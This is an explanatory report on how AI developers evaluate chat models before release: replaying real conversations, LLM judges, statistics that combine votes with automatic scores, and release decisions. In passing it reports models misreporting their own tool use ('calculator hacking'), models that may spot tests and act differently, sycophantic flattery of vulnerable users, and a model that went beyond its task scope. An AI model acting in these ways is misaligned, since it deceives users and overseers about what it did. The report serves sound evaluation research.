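Itzhak and colleagues then automated this process for coding problems. They described four users, from a beginner to an advanced developer, and had a language model rewrite each problem as each user might ask it. LLM judges compared two models' answers using each user's criteria. If only one answer contained a working program, that answer won automatically. The table shows how often GPT-5.1 won on one of the two coding benchmarks.

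| Opponent and prompts | Beginner | Intermediate learner | AI researcher | Advanced developer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B, original prompts | 3% | 1% | 8% | 91% |
| GPT-OSS-20B, personalised prompts | 77% | 55% | 43% | 58% |
| GPT-4o, original prompts | 9% | 16% | 63% | 88% |
| GPT-4o, personalised prompts | 94% | 77% | 97% | 82% |

Both kinds of personalisation changed the winner. With the original prompts, the judges read the same answers for all four users, so the difference between 3% and 91% comes from the criteria alone. Personalising the prompts reversed the result for the beginner and the intermediate learner against both opponents. Neutral rewording changed GPT-5.1's win rates by no more than 7 points, so the wording alone doesn't explain the reversal.

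A likely reason is that GPT-5.1 tended to give short solutions by default, while GPT-OSS-20B explained its code like a tutor. A beginner's own prompt would often ask for an explanation, which GPT-5.1 could then provide. The effect was weaker in the comparison between two sizes of Qwen3, where the beginner's result didn't change.

The users in this experiment were imaginary. Six graduate students checked a sample of 32 comparisons and agreed with the LLM judges 89% of the time on the original prompts. Only eight comparisons used personalised prompts, so the study provides little evidence about what real beginners would choose. Still, it suggests that a team should record who made a complaint and what they were trying to do, because a scoring rule written for an expert could miss a beginner's problem.

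### Replaying real conversations

A developer can give a candidate model conversations that people had with its predecessor instead of writing new prompts. OpenAI researchers described an early version of this approach in 2025. A fuller account followed in June 2026 in OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* and in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, a paper by Williams, Sheahan and colleagues.

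The researchers pick user messages at random from recent ChatGPT traffic, delete everything after each one and have the candidate model write the next answer. A language model searches the new answers for unfamiliar kinds of misbehaviour. Other models, with fixed instructions, count known kinds, such as lying about the use of tools. The researchers use the resulting rates to forecast how often the candidate will misbehave after release. If OpenAI releases it, they measure the same rates in its real conversations to check the forecasts.

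The method, replay, was tested on about 1.3 million conversations from four releases in the GPT-5 series. Its forecasts of misbehaviour rates were typically off by a factor of 1.5. Replay was most useful when a type of misbehaviour became much more or less common. In 13 cases, the rate of a type of forbidden content changed by at least a factor of 1.5, and replay correctly predicted the direction in 12 of them. OpenAI's existing test, a set of difficult prompts that had caused failures before, did about as well as guessing, with 7 of 13 correct.

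The researchers had predicted that replay would be more accurate overall for GPT-5.4 than assuming that the previous model's rates would continue. The results did not support this, partly because many of the rates had barely changed.

The largest error involved "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched for something. Replay predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 answers from GPT-5.4, but the real rate was 35.2. Williams and colleagues attribute most of their largest errors to differences between the test system and the live product. They estimate that the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5 if the two had matched perfectly.

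Realistic conversations also make it harder for a model to recognise a test and behave differently. When the researchers asked GPT-5.2 to identify evaluations, it flagged 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of replayed ones, but about 99 to 100% of conversations from traditional tests.

Reading so many conversations raises privacy concerns, so OpenAI used only conversations from users who let it use their data to improve its models. It left out temporary chats, business accounts and traffic from other companies' software. Software removed account identifiers and other identifying details before the analysis, and the researchers published only overall rates. For technical reasons, they also excluded conversations with attached files. The forecasts may therefore not hold for business customers or people who upload documents.

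Outsiders can use public conversations instead. In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) replayed about 100,000 WildChat conversations to predict misalignments, although the conversations were two to three years old. For the GPT-5 models in the main paper, the predictions were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 when using recent ChatGPT data. Predictions were much worse for faults linked to long tasks that use tools, which are rare in WildChat.

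Replay tests only one answer at a time. In the worked example, a replayed conversation might already contain a 140-word answer from the old model, and the candidate might copy its length and fail, even if it would have kept its own answers short from the start. The written test avoids this because the candidate produces every answer itself, but the later requests stay the same whatever the candidate writes. Williams and colleagues found that simulating several turns didn't meaningfully improve their forecasts, but they were measuring misbehaviour in single answers rather than forgotten instructions.

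### Old faults and new targets

A test made from a complaint covers only a fault that someone has already noticed. Calculator hacking first appeared in GPT-5.1, so complaints about earlier models could not have produced a test for it. According to a later analysis, replay would have revealed it before release, because the search for unfamiliar behaviour doesn't depend on a list of known faults. But replay can miss rare problems. A failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations has only about a 10% chance of appearing in a sample of one million.

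Tests built from past failures also misrepresent how often a model fails. In its report on GPT-5.4, OpenAI notes that it built its difficult prompts around cases that existing models handled badly, and that the error rates don't represent average use. Similarly, a 60% pass rate on the 40 invented conversations doesn't mean that the model forgets instructions in 40% of all conversations.

A test also becomes less informative once a team trains towards it, as happened with IFEval. In the worked example, a developer could generate thousands of conversations with word limits and train the model on them. The model might then score 40 out of 40 because it had learned to give everyone short answers.

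Training against known faults can still work. After incidents with a model built for long tasks, OpenAI turned the failures it had seen into tests, and it reports that better results on these tests led to safer behaviour in real use. A team can check whether an improvement extends beyond the test by holding back conversations with different kinds of instruction and adding new ones from later complaints. The Tülu 3 team held back whole benchmarks in a similar way. Lin and colleagues released a second version of WildBench two months after the first and arranged for its tasks to stay out of the public WildChat data.

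The team should also keep counting how often visitors make the original complaint. If the test score rises but visitors report forgotten instructions as often as before, the fix probably hasn't improved the conversations they were complaining about.

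## Statistical methods for weighting the two signals

A team with both automatic scores and votes for a new version may want to combine them into one number. The right method depends on what the number should estimate. If the team wants to know which version users would choose, votes are direct evidence and an automatic score is an inexpensive proxy for them. If it wants to know something neither signal measures directly, such as whether the model will stay useful for months, both are imperfect evidence, and a formula designed to predict votes can give a bad answer.

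### Adding judged prompts to a small set of votes

Suppose a lab has 500 blind votes comparing its new version with its old one, and the new version wins 52% of them. The lab also has both versions answer 10,000 other prompts from the same playground and asks an LLM judge to pick the winners. The judge picks the new version 58% of the time. The margin of error is about ±1 point for the judge's figure and ±4.4 points for the votes, so the lab might be tempted to rely on the judge.

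But the judge's verdicts may not match users' preferences. *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2024) shows that even a judge that agrees with people in 85% of cases can misstate a win rate by as much as 15 points, because all of its disagreements could favour the same model.

Prediction-powered inference, which Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, uses the judge's verdicts without assuming that they are right. The lab also runs the judge on the 500 comparisons that people voted on. Suppose the judge picks the new version in 55% of these. It picked the new version in 58% of the other prompts, so the 500 prompts were probably a little harder on the new version than the playground's prompts usually are. The lab can adjust the votes for this:

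estimate = Ȳ + λ(f̄_N − f̄_n).

Ȳ is the new version's share of the n human votes, f̄_n is its share of the judge's verdicts on the same n comparisons, and f̄_N is its share of the verdicts on the N prompts that only the judge saw. If both sets of prompts are drawn at random from the same pool, the difference between f̄_N and f̄_n is zero on average, however biased the judge is. The estimate is therefore unbiased for any fixed λ.

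The original method used λ = 1, which would give 52 + 3 = 55%. With a poor judge, this can be less precise than using the votes alone. Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic (2023), in *PPI++*, proposed choosing λ from the data. The variance of the estimate is

Var(Y)/n + λ² Var(f)(1/n + 1/N) − 2λ Cov(Y, f)/n.

The first term is the noise in the votes, the second is the noise that the judge's verdicts add, and the third is the noise that the correction removes because votes and verdicts tend to move together. The variance is smallest when

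λ = Cov(Y, f) / ((1 + n/N) Var(f)).

With this λ, the variance equals that of the votes alone multiplied by

1 − ρ²N/(N + n),

where ρ is the correlation between people's votes and the judge's verdicts on the same comparisons. If the two are unrelated, λ is zero and the lab is left with its votes.

If ρ is 0.6, the multiplier is 1 − 0.36 × 10,000/10,500, or about 0.657. The 500 votes are then as informative as about 761 votes (500/0.657) would be without a judge. *Industrializing Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) calls this larger number the effective sample size. If votes and verdicts vary equally, λ is 0.6/1.05, or 0.57, and the estimated win rate is 53.7%, with a margin of about ±3.6 points. The lab still can't be sure that users prefer the new version, although the judge's 58% would have looked conclusive.

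| Correlation between votes and verdicts | What 500 votes are worth with 10,000 judged prompts | With unlimited judged prompts |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 547 | 549 |
| 0.5 | 656 | 667 |
| 0.6 | 761 | 781 |
| 0.8 | 1,280 | 1,389 |
| 0.9 | 2,188 | 2,632 |

Judging more than 10,000 prompts would add little unless the judge were very good. A lab with money to spend should improve the judge or collect more votes.

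### How many votes judges save in practice

A correlation of 0.6 between individual votes and verdicts is optimistic. WildBench's correlation of 0.95 with votes in RSI Arena was for the ranking of ten models, after averaging over many answers. Prediction-powered inference depends on the correlation for individual votes, which is much lower because two people often choose differently when they see the same pair of answers.

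Zhou, Song and Zanette (2025), in *Accelerating Unbiased LLM Evaluation via Synthetic Feedback*, measured the savings on Chatbot Arena votes using a closely related method, in which the share of votes saved is ρ² when judged prompts are plentiful. With GPT-4 as the judge, the saving averaged 12.2% across pairs of models, which corresponds to a ρ of about 0.35. At that rate, 500 votes combined with GPT-4's verdicts give the same precision as about 570 votes alone. When the researchers repeatedly drew small samples of the votes, the reduction in error matched the predicted savings. GPT-4's verdicts alone gave much larger errors.

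Training the judge on earlier votes helped more than using a larger model. A reward model with 8 billion parameters reduced the number of votes needed by 8.3% at first, and by 24.8% after Zhou and colleagues fine-tuned it on votes about other models. It may have learned some of the voters' biases, such as a preference for long answers, which would help it predict votes but make it a worse judge of quality.

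Individual votes are also hard to predict with newer judges. *Do More Predictions Improve Statistical Inference?* (2026) reports that GPT-5.2 matched 68.3% of human preferences in a set of LMArena votes. If the votes were evenly split and included no ties, the correlation would be 2 × 0.683 − 1, or about 0.37, and the saving would be about 13%.

Dorner and colleagues prove that if the judge is no more accurate than the model under evaluation, no method of correcting its bias can reduce the number of human labels needed by more than half. If a lab's new model is better than any available judge, a test that would otherwise need 1,000 human labels therefore still needs at least 500. The proof covers evaluations that mark each answer right or wrong. In experiments on MMLU and MT-Bench, the researchers saw larger reductions only when leading models judged much weaker ones.

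These savings are modest, but relying on the judge alone can be badly misleading. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (Gao, Sicilia and Shi, 2026) compared machine translation systems using an LLM-based metric. The 95% confidence intervals from the metric alone contained the true difference only about 30% of the time. Prediction-powered intervals contained it close to 95% of the time and were narrower than those from human ratings alone.

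Gao and colleagues also found that raters should score both systems on the same inputs. Using separate inputs raised the variance of the prediction-powered estimate by an average of 11 to 167%, depending on the dataset. Blind comparisons meet this condition, but thumbs ratings don't. With few human ratings, the usual formula can underestimate the uncertainty because the lab estimates λ from the same small sample. In simulations, the standard test then gave false positives more than 5% of the time. A permutation test, which repeatedly flips the signs of the differences between the systems at random, was more reliable but less likely to detect real differences.

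### Choosing which answers people should rate

A lab that pays annotators can also use the judge before collecting ratings. The lab sorts the comparisons into, say, ten groups by the judge's score, has people rate the same share of each group, and weights each group's average by the group's size. The sample then can't contain too many comparisons that the judge scores as easy wins for one model.

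Liu, Zou and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores* on three sets of human preferences, including votes from Chatbot Arena. With the same number of ratings, sampling without these groups gave a mean squared error 7 to 62% higher. With the groups in place, even the best possible linear correction, calculated from all the human ratings, reduced the error by only another 1 to 3.5%. Grouping and correction use much the same information, so a lab that does one gains little from adding the other.

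The groups must not be too small. In one dataset with several task categories, spreading 100 ratings over ten groups per category left most groups with two ratings each. Five groups per category worked better. Liu and colleagues also found that more accurate estimates for individual systems didn't always make it easier to pick the best one. A playground can't use this sampling method directly, because visitors choose their own prompts.

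Public arenas often choose to compare models that are hard to separate, but their ranks can still be very uncertain. In *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback*, Sargent, Sun and colleagues (2026) cite Arena's mathematics leaderboard in October 2026, where the top model's possible ranks ran from 1 to 29. Their method adds a judge's verdicts to the human votes and, like Arena's calculation, gives less weight to comparisons that Arena shows often.

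In Sargent and colleagues' experiments, adding the judge gave narrower intervals than votes alone, though a reward model stood in for the voters. The researchers also prove that even with a good judge, an arena that gradually stops asking people about a pair of models loses precision on that pair, because people's choices are partly unpredictable and some of the information can come only from them.

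All of these methods estimate what voters would choose. If voters prefer a confident answer that contains a wrong figure, a larger effective sample only makes the estimate of that preference more precise. The methods also need people to vote on a random sample of the prompts that matter. If visitors skip the vote whenever the answers are long, the 500 votes provide little information about long answers, and the judge's verdicts can't reliably make up for the missing votes.

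### When neither signal measures the target

In this invented example, the lab wants to estimate how well the new version would serve people over several months. It has put a benchmark and the votes on the same 100-point scale. The benchmark's error has a standard deviation of 2 points, the votes' error has a standard deviation of 4 points, and the two errors are independent. The votes are also biased upward by 3 points, perhaps because the new version flatters people.

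If the lab ignores the bias, the standard approach is to weight each signal by one divided by its variance. The votes' weight is

(1/4²) / (1/2² + 1/4²) = 0.0625 / 0.3125 = 20%.

To account for the bias, the lab adds its square to the votes' variance, which gives 16 + 9 = 25. The weight becomes

(1/25) / (1/4 + 1/25) = 0.04 / 0.29 = 14%.

This weight minimises the mean squared error of the combined estimate if the benchmark has no bias. With only these votes, the choice of weight makes little difference. The typical error (the square root of the mean squared error) is 1.89 points with the first weight and 1.86 with the second, compared with 2 points for the benchmark alone.

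The difference grows as votes accumulate. Four times as many votes halve their random error, but the bias is still 3 points.

| Number of votes | Random error of votes | Votes' weight, ignoring bias | Typical error | Votes' weight, counting bias | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original number | 4.0 | 20% | 1.89 | 14% | 1.86 |
| 4 times as many | 2.0 | 50% | 2.06 | 24% | 1.75 |
| 16 times as many | 1.0 | 80% | 2.56 | 29% | 1.69 |
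| 100 times as many | 0.4 | 96% | 2.91 | 30% | 1.67 |

If a lab ignores the bias in testers' votes, collecting more votes makes its estimate worse. With four times as many votes, the estimate would be worse than one based on the benchmark alone. If the lab accounts for the bias, more votes always improve the estimate, but their weight never exceeds 31%. The same calculation applies to a biased benchmark with thousands of questions, which would get too much weight if the lab considered only its small margin of error.

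Estimating the size of the bias is the hard part. The lab needs some direct evidence of usefulness, such as experts' checks of a sample of answers or interviews with users a month later. If it knew the bias was exactly 3 points, it could subtract 3 from the votes and go back to a weight of 20%. Usually it will have only a rough estimate, and adding the square of that estimate keeps the votes from getting too much weight.

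A bias affects a comparison only if it differs between the versions. If voters overrate both versions by 3 points, the error cancels. The lab should therefore worry most when the new version differs from the old one in something that voters are known to reward, such as length or agreement.

### Learning weights from past releases

A lab with a long record of launches could estimate the weights from that record instead of assuming them. Internet companies face a similar problem when they test product changes, because the outcome they care about is often slow and noisy. They use proxy metrics, which respond faster and should predict that outcome. *Pareto optimal proxy metrics* (2023) describes the main trade-off, which is that a proxy that reacts to changes within a short test may track the long-term result poorly, and vice versa.

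*Choosing a Proxy Metric from Past Experiments* (Tripuraneni, Richardson and colleagues, 2023) uses a large collection of randomised experiments on a recommendation system to learn how to combine several proxies. The resulting proxies compared favourably with several simpler alternatives.

To do the same for a chat model, a lab would need a set of past changes, each tested by giving the new version to one random group of users and the old version to another. For each change, it would record the effects on the benchmark, users' votes and the long-term outcome, along with the uncertainty of each estimate. It would also need to choose a sensible long-term outcome. Continued use is easy to record, but people in the experiments by Cheng and colleagues were more willing to return to a model that took their side, so weights that predict continued use could favour sycophancy.

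The obvious next step is to regress the long-term effects on the short-term ones, but noise distorts the result. If a set of past tests measured the effect on votes and on retention (the share of users who stay), the slope of a simple regression would be approximately

(covariance of true effects + covariance of errors) / (variance of true effects on votes + variance of errors in votes).

Suppose the true effects on votes and the errors in measuring them each have a variance of 1. If the true effects on votes and retention have a covariance of 0.5, and their measurement errors are unrelated, the true slope is 0.5, but noise halves the regression's estimate to 0.5/2, or 0.25. Now suppose the true effects are unrelated but the errors have a covariance of 0.5, which can happen when both measurements come from the same people. If the group with the new version happens to contain more enthusiasts,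 it will give better ratings and also stay longer. The regression again gives 0.25, although the true slope is zero.

*Improve Your Next Experiment by Learning Better Proxy Metrics From Past Experiments* (Bibaut, Chou and colleagues, 2024) presents corrections developed at Netflix. One, according to thenote.app's summary, estimates the covariance of the errors and subtracts it. Another approach is to split each experiment's users in two and measure the short-term effect in one half and the long-term effect in the other, so that the same lucky sample can't raise both.

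### How the weights change with the size of a test

Even good past data doesn't produce one permanent set of weights, as Chou (2026) shows in *Blending Proxy Metrics with a North Star*, using 15 Netflix A/B tests with 50 versions of the product between them. The company wanted to increase plays, but clicks were much easier to measure. The effects on clicks were spread over about 12 times their average standard error, compared with only twice for plays. Chou calculated how to weight the two estimates so that launch decisions would increase plays as much as possible. For reasonably large tests, the weights are approximately proportional to

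(Σ + (1 + z²) × 2Ω/n)⁻¹ Γ.

Σ describes how the true effects on clicks and plays vary together across experiments, Ω is the noise in individual users' behaviour, and n is the number of users in each group. Γ measures how closely each true effect is related to the true effect on plays, and z is how many standard errors above zero a result must be before the company launches the change. As n grows, the noise term shrinks towards zero and the weight shifts entirely to plays.

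For tests with fewer than about 2 million users per group, the best rule used only clicks. At the typical size of 5 million, clicks had a weight of 52% and plays 48%. At 25 million, plays had a weight of about 90%. Chou estimated that the blend did better than either measure alone, except in the smallest tests, where it matched clicks. The weights depend on Netflix's data and on the units of each measure, so another company can't copy them.

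In Chou's simulations, relying on the proxy alone became riskier as tests grew. Larger tests were more likely to lead to approval of a change that had no effect on the target, because they could detect a small real effect on the proxy. A lab that treated votes as a proxy for usefulness would face the same problem as it collected more of them.

Few model developers have enough launches to repeat this analysis. OpenAI made five major updates to GPT-4o in a year, and Meta's account of its social chat model covers 15 versions. If the correlation between a benchmark and a long-term outcome were 0.8 across five launches, its approximate 95% interval would run from −0.3 to 0.99. Fifteen launches would narrow the interval to between 0.5 and 0.9, but this calculation covers only one benchmark and doesn't estimate weights for several signals at once.

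The launches also have to be comparable, but developers replace saturated benchmarks, voters become stricter, and each new training method can change what a score means. Versions that do badly on benchmarks rarely reach users, so the record contains little evidence about whether they would have failed. A company may also replace a model before anyone can measure its effect over six months, unless it keeps some users on the old version.

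Developers could get more data by testing many small changes, such as different system prompts or settings. This would show how votes relate to later use for such changes, but the relationship might not hold for a newly trained model. RSI Arena gives reason for caution, since its benchmark scores tracked votes across models much better than they tracked changes from one version to the next.

### Why there is no fixed ratio

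The same votes can deserve very different weights in different decisions, so no formula here supports a fixed rule such as "60% benchmarks, 40% votes". For the tone of a consumer product, users' preference is close to the target itself, so the lab can use prediction-powered inference, with the automatic score only refining the votes. For medical advice, accuracy matters more than whether users like the answer, and the votes may have a large bias.

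Training also changes the best weight for each signal. Suppose the lab in the invented example used its votes for preference optimisation, or tried dozens of variants and kept the most popular. If this doubled the votes' bias to 6 points, their best weight would fall from 14% to 7%. If the lab had instead trained towards the benchmark until the benchmark score overstated the new version's quality by 4 points, while the votes still overstated it by 3, the best weight for the votes would rise to 38%.

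In that last case, even the best weighted average would overrate the new version by about 3.6 points. Because both signals err in the same direction, no weighted average can bring the bias below 3 points. Such a shared bias could easily occur in practice, since LLM judges and voters both tend to favour long answers. The lab would gain more from new evidence, such as unseen test questions or a blind check by experts, than from adjusting the weights.

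## How developers weigh the two when deciding on a release

Deadlines often force developers to decide whether to launch a model before they can gather more evidence. The best-documented example is the GPT-4o update that OpenAI launched in April 2025 and withdrew within days. Outside users who tried it before launch liked it, but some of the company's own testers had doubts.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

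OpenAI prepares an update by testing many small changes to its training separately, then combining them into one model. In this update, the changes concerned user feedback, fresher data and memory, which lets ChatGPT draw on a person's earlier conversations. One added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

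The combined model then went through four kinds of review.

| Review step | What OpenAI looks at | Result for this update |
|---|---|---|
| Offline evaluations | Benchmarks for mathematics, coding, chat, personality and general usefulness | Generally good |
| Hands-on testing | How the model behaves in conversations with experienced staff | Some testers felt it was slightly off |
| Safety evaluations | Mainly help for malicious users, plus answers on topics such as suicide and health | Did not stop the launch |
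| Small A/B test | Thumbs ratings, choices between two answers, patterns of use | Users seemed to like it |

A model had to pass OpenAI's safety evaluations before launch, whatever its other results. OpenAI used its tests for deception and invented facts mostly to track progress. Its release process had no test for sycophancy, although its Model Spec discouraged sycophancy and its researchers were studying related problems, such as emotional reliance.

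Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025), in the New York Times investigation *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality*, add details from current and former employees. OpenAI made many candidate versions, kept the handful with the highest intelligence and safety scores, and tested those on users. People preferred the answers of a version called HH and were more likely to come back to it daily. But the Model Behavior team, which was responsible for ChatGPT's tone, found that HH pushed too hard to keep conversations going and validated users too much.

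The two accounts differ on how clear the warning was. OpenAI says its hands-on testers did not explicitly flag sycophancy and that some were more concerned about the change in tone and style. Three employees told the Times that the Model Behavior team had set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy in HH. Both could be true if the discussion never reached the formal test results. If the employees are right, OpenAI had a specific warning it could have checked, and the decision to release the model was more at fault than the testing.

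OpenAI considered holding the update back because of the testers' doubts, but launched it because the users who had tried it responded well. In *Sycophancy and the art of the model*, Lambert (2025) estimates that a company like OpenAI checks hundreds of signals before a release. Nearly all of them looked good, and researchers are used to trusting measurements over gut feelings. This is an outsider's commentary, but it fits OpenAI's own description of the choice.

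The rollout began on Thursday, April 24, and reached everyone on Friday. Users soon complained that the model flattered them absurdly. By Sunday, OpenAI had concluded that the model was not behaving as intended, and that night the company changed the system prompt to reduce the problem. On Monday it began restoring an earlier version, which took about 24 hours.

In its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback. The system prompt may have contributed too. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* quotes Aidan McLaughlin, an OpenAI model designer, who said the update had launched with a system message that had "unintended behavior effects". If the A/B test used a different message, its users tried a slightly different product from the one OpenAI launched, but neither account makes clear whether it did.

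Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the earlier version OpenAI restored, called GG, was also sycophantic, but that OpenAI didn't want to go back further and lose its gains in mathematics, science and coding. They found nearly 50 cases of people having mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, including nine people who went to hospital and three who died. These cases show how serious the harm can be when a model keeps agreeing with a vulnerable person, but they don't prove that any one version caused a crisis, and they can't be used to measure the effect of HH, which was live for only a few days.

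### What OpenAI changed

In May 2025, OpenAI promised to treat behaviour problems such as deception, unreliability and an unsuitable personality as reasons to block a launch. It said it would do this based on imperfect measurements or testers' impressions, even when A/B results looked good. It also promised to give hands-on testing more weight, add sycophancy tests, improve its A/B tests and announce small updates. The opt-in alpha phase was part of the same plan.

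OpenAI soon added the sycophancy tests. For GPT-5, released in August 2025, it scored answers for sycophancy and used the scores as a reward in training, according to its *GPT-5 System Card* (2025). On a fixed set of prompts, the main chat model scored 0.052 for sycophancy, compared with 0.145 for the latest GPT-4o, a fall of 64%. In random samples from early A/B tests, sycophancy was 69% less common in answers to free users and 75% less common in answers to paying users.

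The live measurement filled a gap in the GPT-4o review, because OpenAI now looked at what the model told A/B users as well as whether they liked it. The close match between the two results is encouraging. But if the training reward and both measurements came from similar automatic graders, all three may have missed the same kinds of flattery.

OpenAI also released GPT-5 even though its main chat model did worse than GPT-4o, by a statistically significant margin, on two categories of forbidden content, threatening hate speech and sexual exploitation. Staff reviewed the declines to decide whether they were serious enough to stop the launch. An existing model, o4-mini, performed similarly on threatening hate speech, and staff who read the sexual exploitation failures judged them to be of low severity. OpenAI went ahead with the launch and promised improvements.

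Later reviews covered more of the personal conversations that OpenAI had neglected. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* describes how the company worked with more than 170 mental health experts for an October 2025 update and created new tests, including one for emotional reliance. When OpenAI tested GPT-5.5 Instant, which became ChatGPT's default model in May 2026, the declines on the emotional reliance test were not statistically significant. OpenAI also checked answers during live experiments and saw no increase in undesirable responses about self-harm, mental health or emotional reliance. The live check matters because a decline on a small test may be real even if it isn't statistically significant.

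Outside testing also expanded, at least among businesses. According to its *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), OpenAI collected feedback from nearly 200 early-access partners before releasing the model. It is unclear whether OpenAI ever ran the opt-in alpha phase, which could have brought in ordinary users.

OpenAI now documents some incremental updates. Its *Deployment safety* page has separate entries for October 2026 updates to GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Axios' *OpenAI makes default ChatGPT more personal* (2026) reported that paying users could keep the previous model for three months after GPT-5.5 Instant became the default. They had no such choice when GPT-5 launched.

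The clearest evidence that a bad test result can stop a launch is an alignment evaluation that OpenAI added before releasing GPT-6 Astra around September 2026. The evaluation could block a model even from internal use, according to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026). Before the release, OpenAI also simulated more than 54,000 of its staff's coding-agent tasks, in which Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol.

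Its successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, was due in October. On September 28, CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* (2026) reported that OpenAI would not release it because it "didn't quite meet the bar". Kanchwala's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026) reported that the model did worse than its predecessor on two tests, one of staying within the scope of its task and one of reporting its own actions.

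OpenAI stopped this launch because of its own tests, and users' opinions played no reported part. We therefore can't tell from this case whether OpenAI would also hold back a popular model because its staff found it slightly off. Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, welcomes the result but argues that a private company shouldn't make such decisions.

Commercial pressure could still push the other way. In October 2025, the head of ChatGPT, Nick Turley, told employees that the safer GPT-5 wasn't connecting with users, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries. His message linked to a memo with a goal of increasing daily users by 5% by the end of the year. Daily return was also one of the measures on which HH had done best.

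### How the Olmo 3 team and Anthropic choose

The Olmo 3 team published an unusually specific selection rule for Olmo 3 Instruct, a version of its model that answers without long reasoning. The rule combines average benchmark score, answer length and hands-on testing, and the team applied it at two stages.

During preference optimisation, the team noticed that its training pairs favoured long answers, so it trained models on versions of the data with different limits on how much longer the better answer could be than the worse one. Models that gave shorter answers scored lower on mathematics benchmarks, but the staff who chatted with the models almost always preferred the shorter, more direct answers, and the team chose usability over the higher scores.

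The team then ran reinforcement learning on two candidates, the one with the best average score and one that scored slightly lower but did better in hands-on testing. To choose the final checkpoint, it ranked the results by average score. When scores were tied, it gave more weight to benchmarks on which longer answers don't help. Finally, staff chatted with the candidates to look for faults the benchmarks didn't cover.

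Hands-on testing influenced the length limit used in reinforcement learning. The team tried limits of 8,000 and 16,000 tokens with both model sizes, and the benchmark scores hardly differed. But in an internal demo, the small model behaved badly when trained with the longer limit, as did the large model when trained with the shorter one, so the team chose 8,000 tokens for the small model and 16,000 for the large one.

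Choosing the more usable model did no lasting harm to performance, since models that started from this shorter-answer version performed better after reinforcement learning. The team suspects that a concise small model makes better use of a fixed token limit. This is one project's experience, and insiders did the hands-on testing, so it isn't evidence of what the public would have chosen.

Anthropic lets early customers influence which version it releases, but says less than the Olmo 3 team about how it chooses. The customers combine benchmark scores with feedback from their own staff. Lovable, which makes an app-building tool, ran benchmarks on Claude Opus 4.6 while its engineers built apps with the model to find its weaknesses. Opus 4.6 scored 90.2% on Harvey's legal benchmark, and one of Harvey's lawyers praised its analysis.

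In these examples the two signals agreed, so they don't show what Anthropic would do if customers disliked a model with excellent scores. Reports that arrive only days before launch probably come too late for much retraining, but early enough for Anthropic to choose another checkpoint, change the system prompt or postpone the release.

After the Claude Code complaints, Anthropic made more specific promises in April 2026. It said that any Claude Code change that might make the model less intelligent would go through broader evaluations, a soak period (a wait during which the company watches for problems) and a gradual rollout. It also said that more staff would use the exact public version, and that it would run a broad suite of tests on each model for every change to the system prompt. Anthropic made these promises only for Claude Code and didn't extend them to model releases in general.

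### Four rules for deciding

Developers could combine benchmarks, outside users' reactions and staff's doubts in several ways. The table applies four possible rules to the GPT-4o update. The false-alarm figures are illustrative. For the row on minimum scores, they assume 20 tests that each wrongly fail 5% of good versions. For the other rows, they assume four independent signals that each wrongly flag 10% of good versions.

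| Rule | Decision on the GPT-4o update | Delay | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted average | Launch | None | Few |
| Minimum scores, then users' preference | Launch, unless one minimum covered sycophancy | Time to run the tests | 64% of good versions fail at least one test |
| Veto for any signal | Block | Until a new version is ready | 34% of good versions blocked |
| Investigation when signals conflict | Hold and look for the cause | Usually days | 34% of good versions delayed, but most eventually released |

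The update would have passed on a weighted average with almost any sensible weights. Suppose the benchmarks and the A/B test each score +1, and the staff's mild doubts score −0.5. The average falls below zero only if the staff's opinion has more than two-thirds of the weight. With weights like that, a vague complaint could block a model that did much better on every other measure.

Judging by the account in the Times, OpenAI roughly followed the rule of setting minimum scores and letting users' preference decide between the versions that passed. HH passed, and users liked it best. The rule failed because no minimum covered sycophancy. A sycophancy test would probably have caught HH, but OpenAI hasn't published HH's score on one.

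The minimum also has to be a fixed level. If a developer requires only that each version be no more than 2 percentage points more sycophantic than the last, five updates could add 10 points. Such a comparison would also have made HH look less unusual, because GG was sycophantic too. A company also has to enforce its minimums. xAI released Grok 4.1 even though the company's tests showed that it was more sycophantic than Grok 4.

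The more minimum scores a model must meet, the more likely a good model is to miss one by chance. If a good model has a 5% chance of failing each of 20 independent tests, it will pass them all only 36% of the time (0.95²⁰). The developer can reduce each test's false-alarm rate to about 0.25%, so that a good model has about a 5% chance of failing any of them. But a model with a fault that lowers its score on a test by three standard errors would then fail that test only 58% of the time, instead of 91%. Roughly doubling the number of prompts in each test restores the 91%. A developer can also reserve the strictest rules for the most serious harms and have staff review other failures, as OpenAI did for GPT-5.

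Letting any single negative signal block a release would have stopped HH, as long as "slightly off" counted as negative. But it would also block about a third of good versions under the table's assumptions. If ten staff members each had a 10% chance of disliking a good model for no important reason, at least one would object 65% of the time. Testers who knew that any objection could block a release might stop reporting mild doubts, and OpenAI would lose the only signal that had pointed to the problem. Blocking HH would also have kept the old model, GG, in place.

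OpenAI could have investigated the testers' doubts before launch by asking them for examples, reading A/B test conversations that users had rated highly, and writing prompts in which a user has a bad idea or a wrong belief. About 120 prompts for each version would have been enough for an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the sycophancy rate from 7% to 19%, as in xAI's test of Grok. OpenAI could also have built on the sycophancy evaluation that Anthropic developed in 2022.

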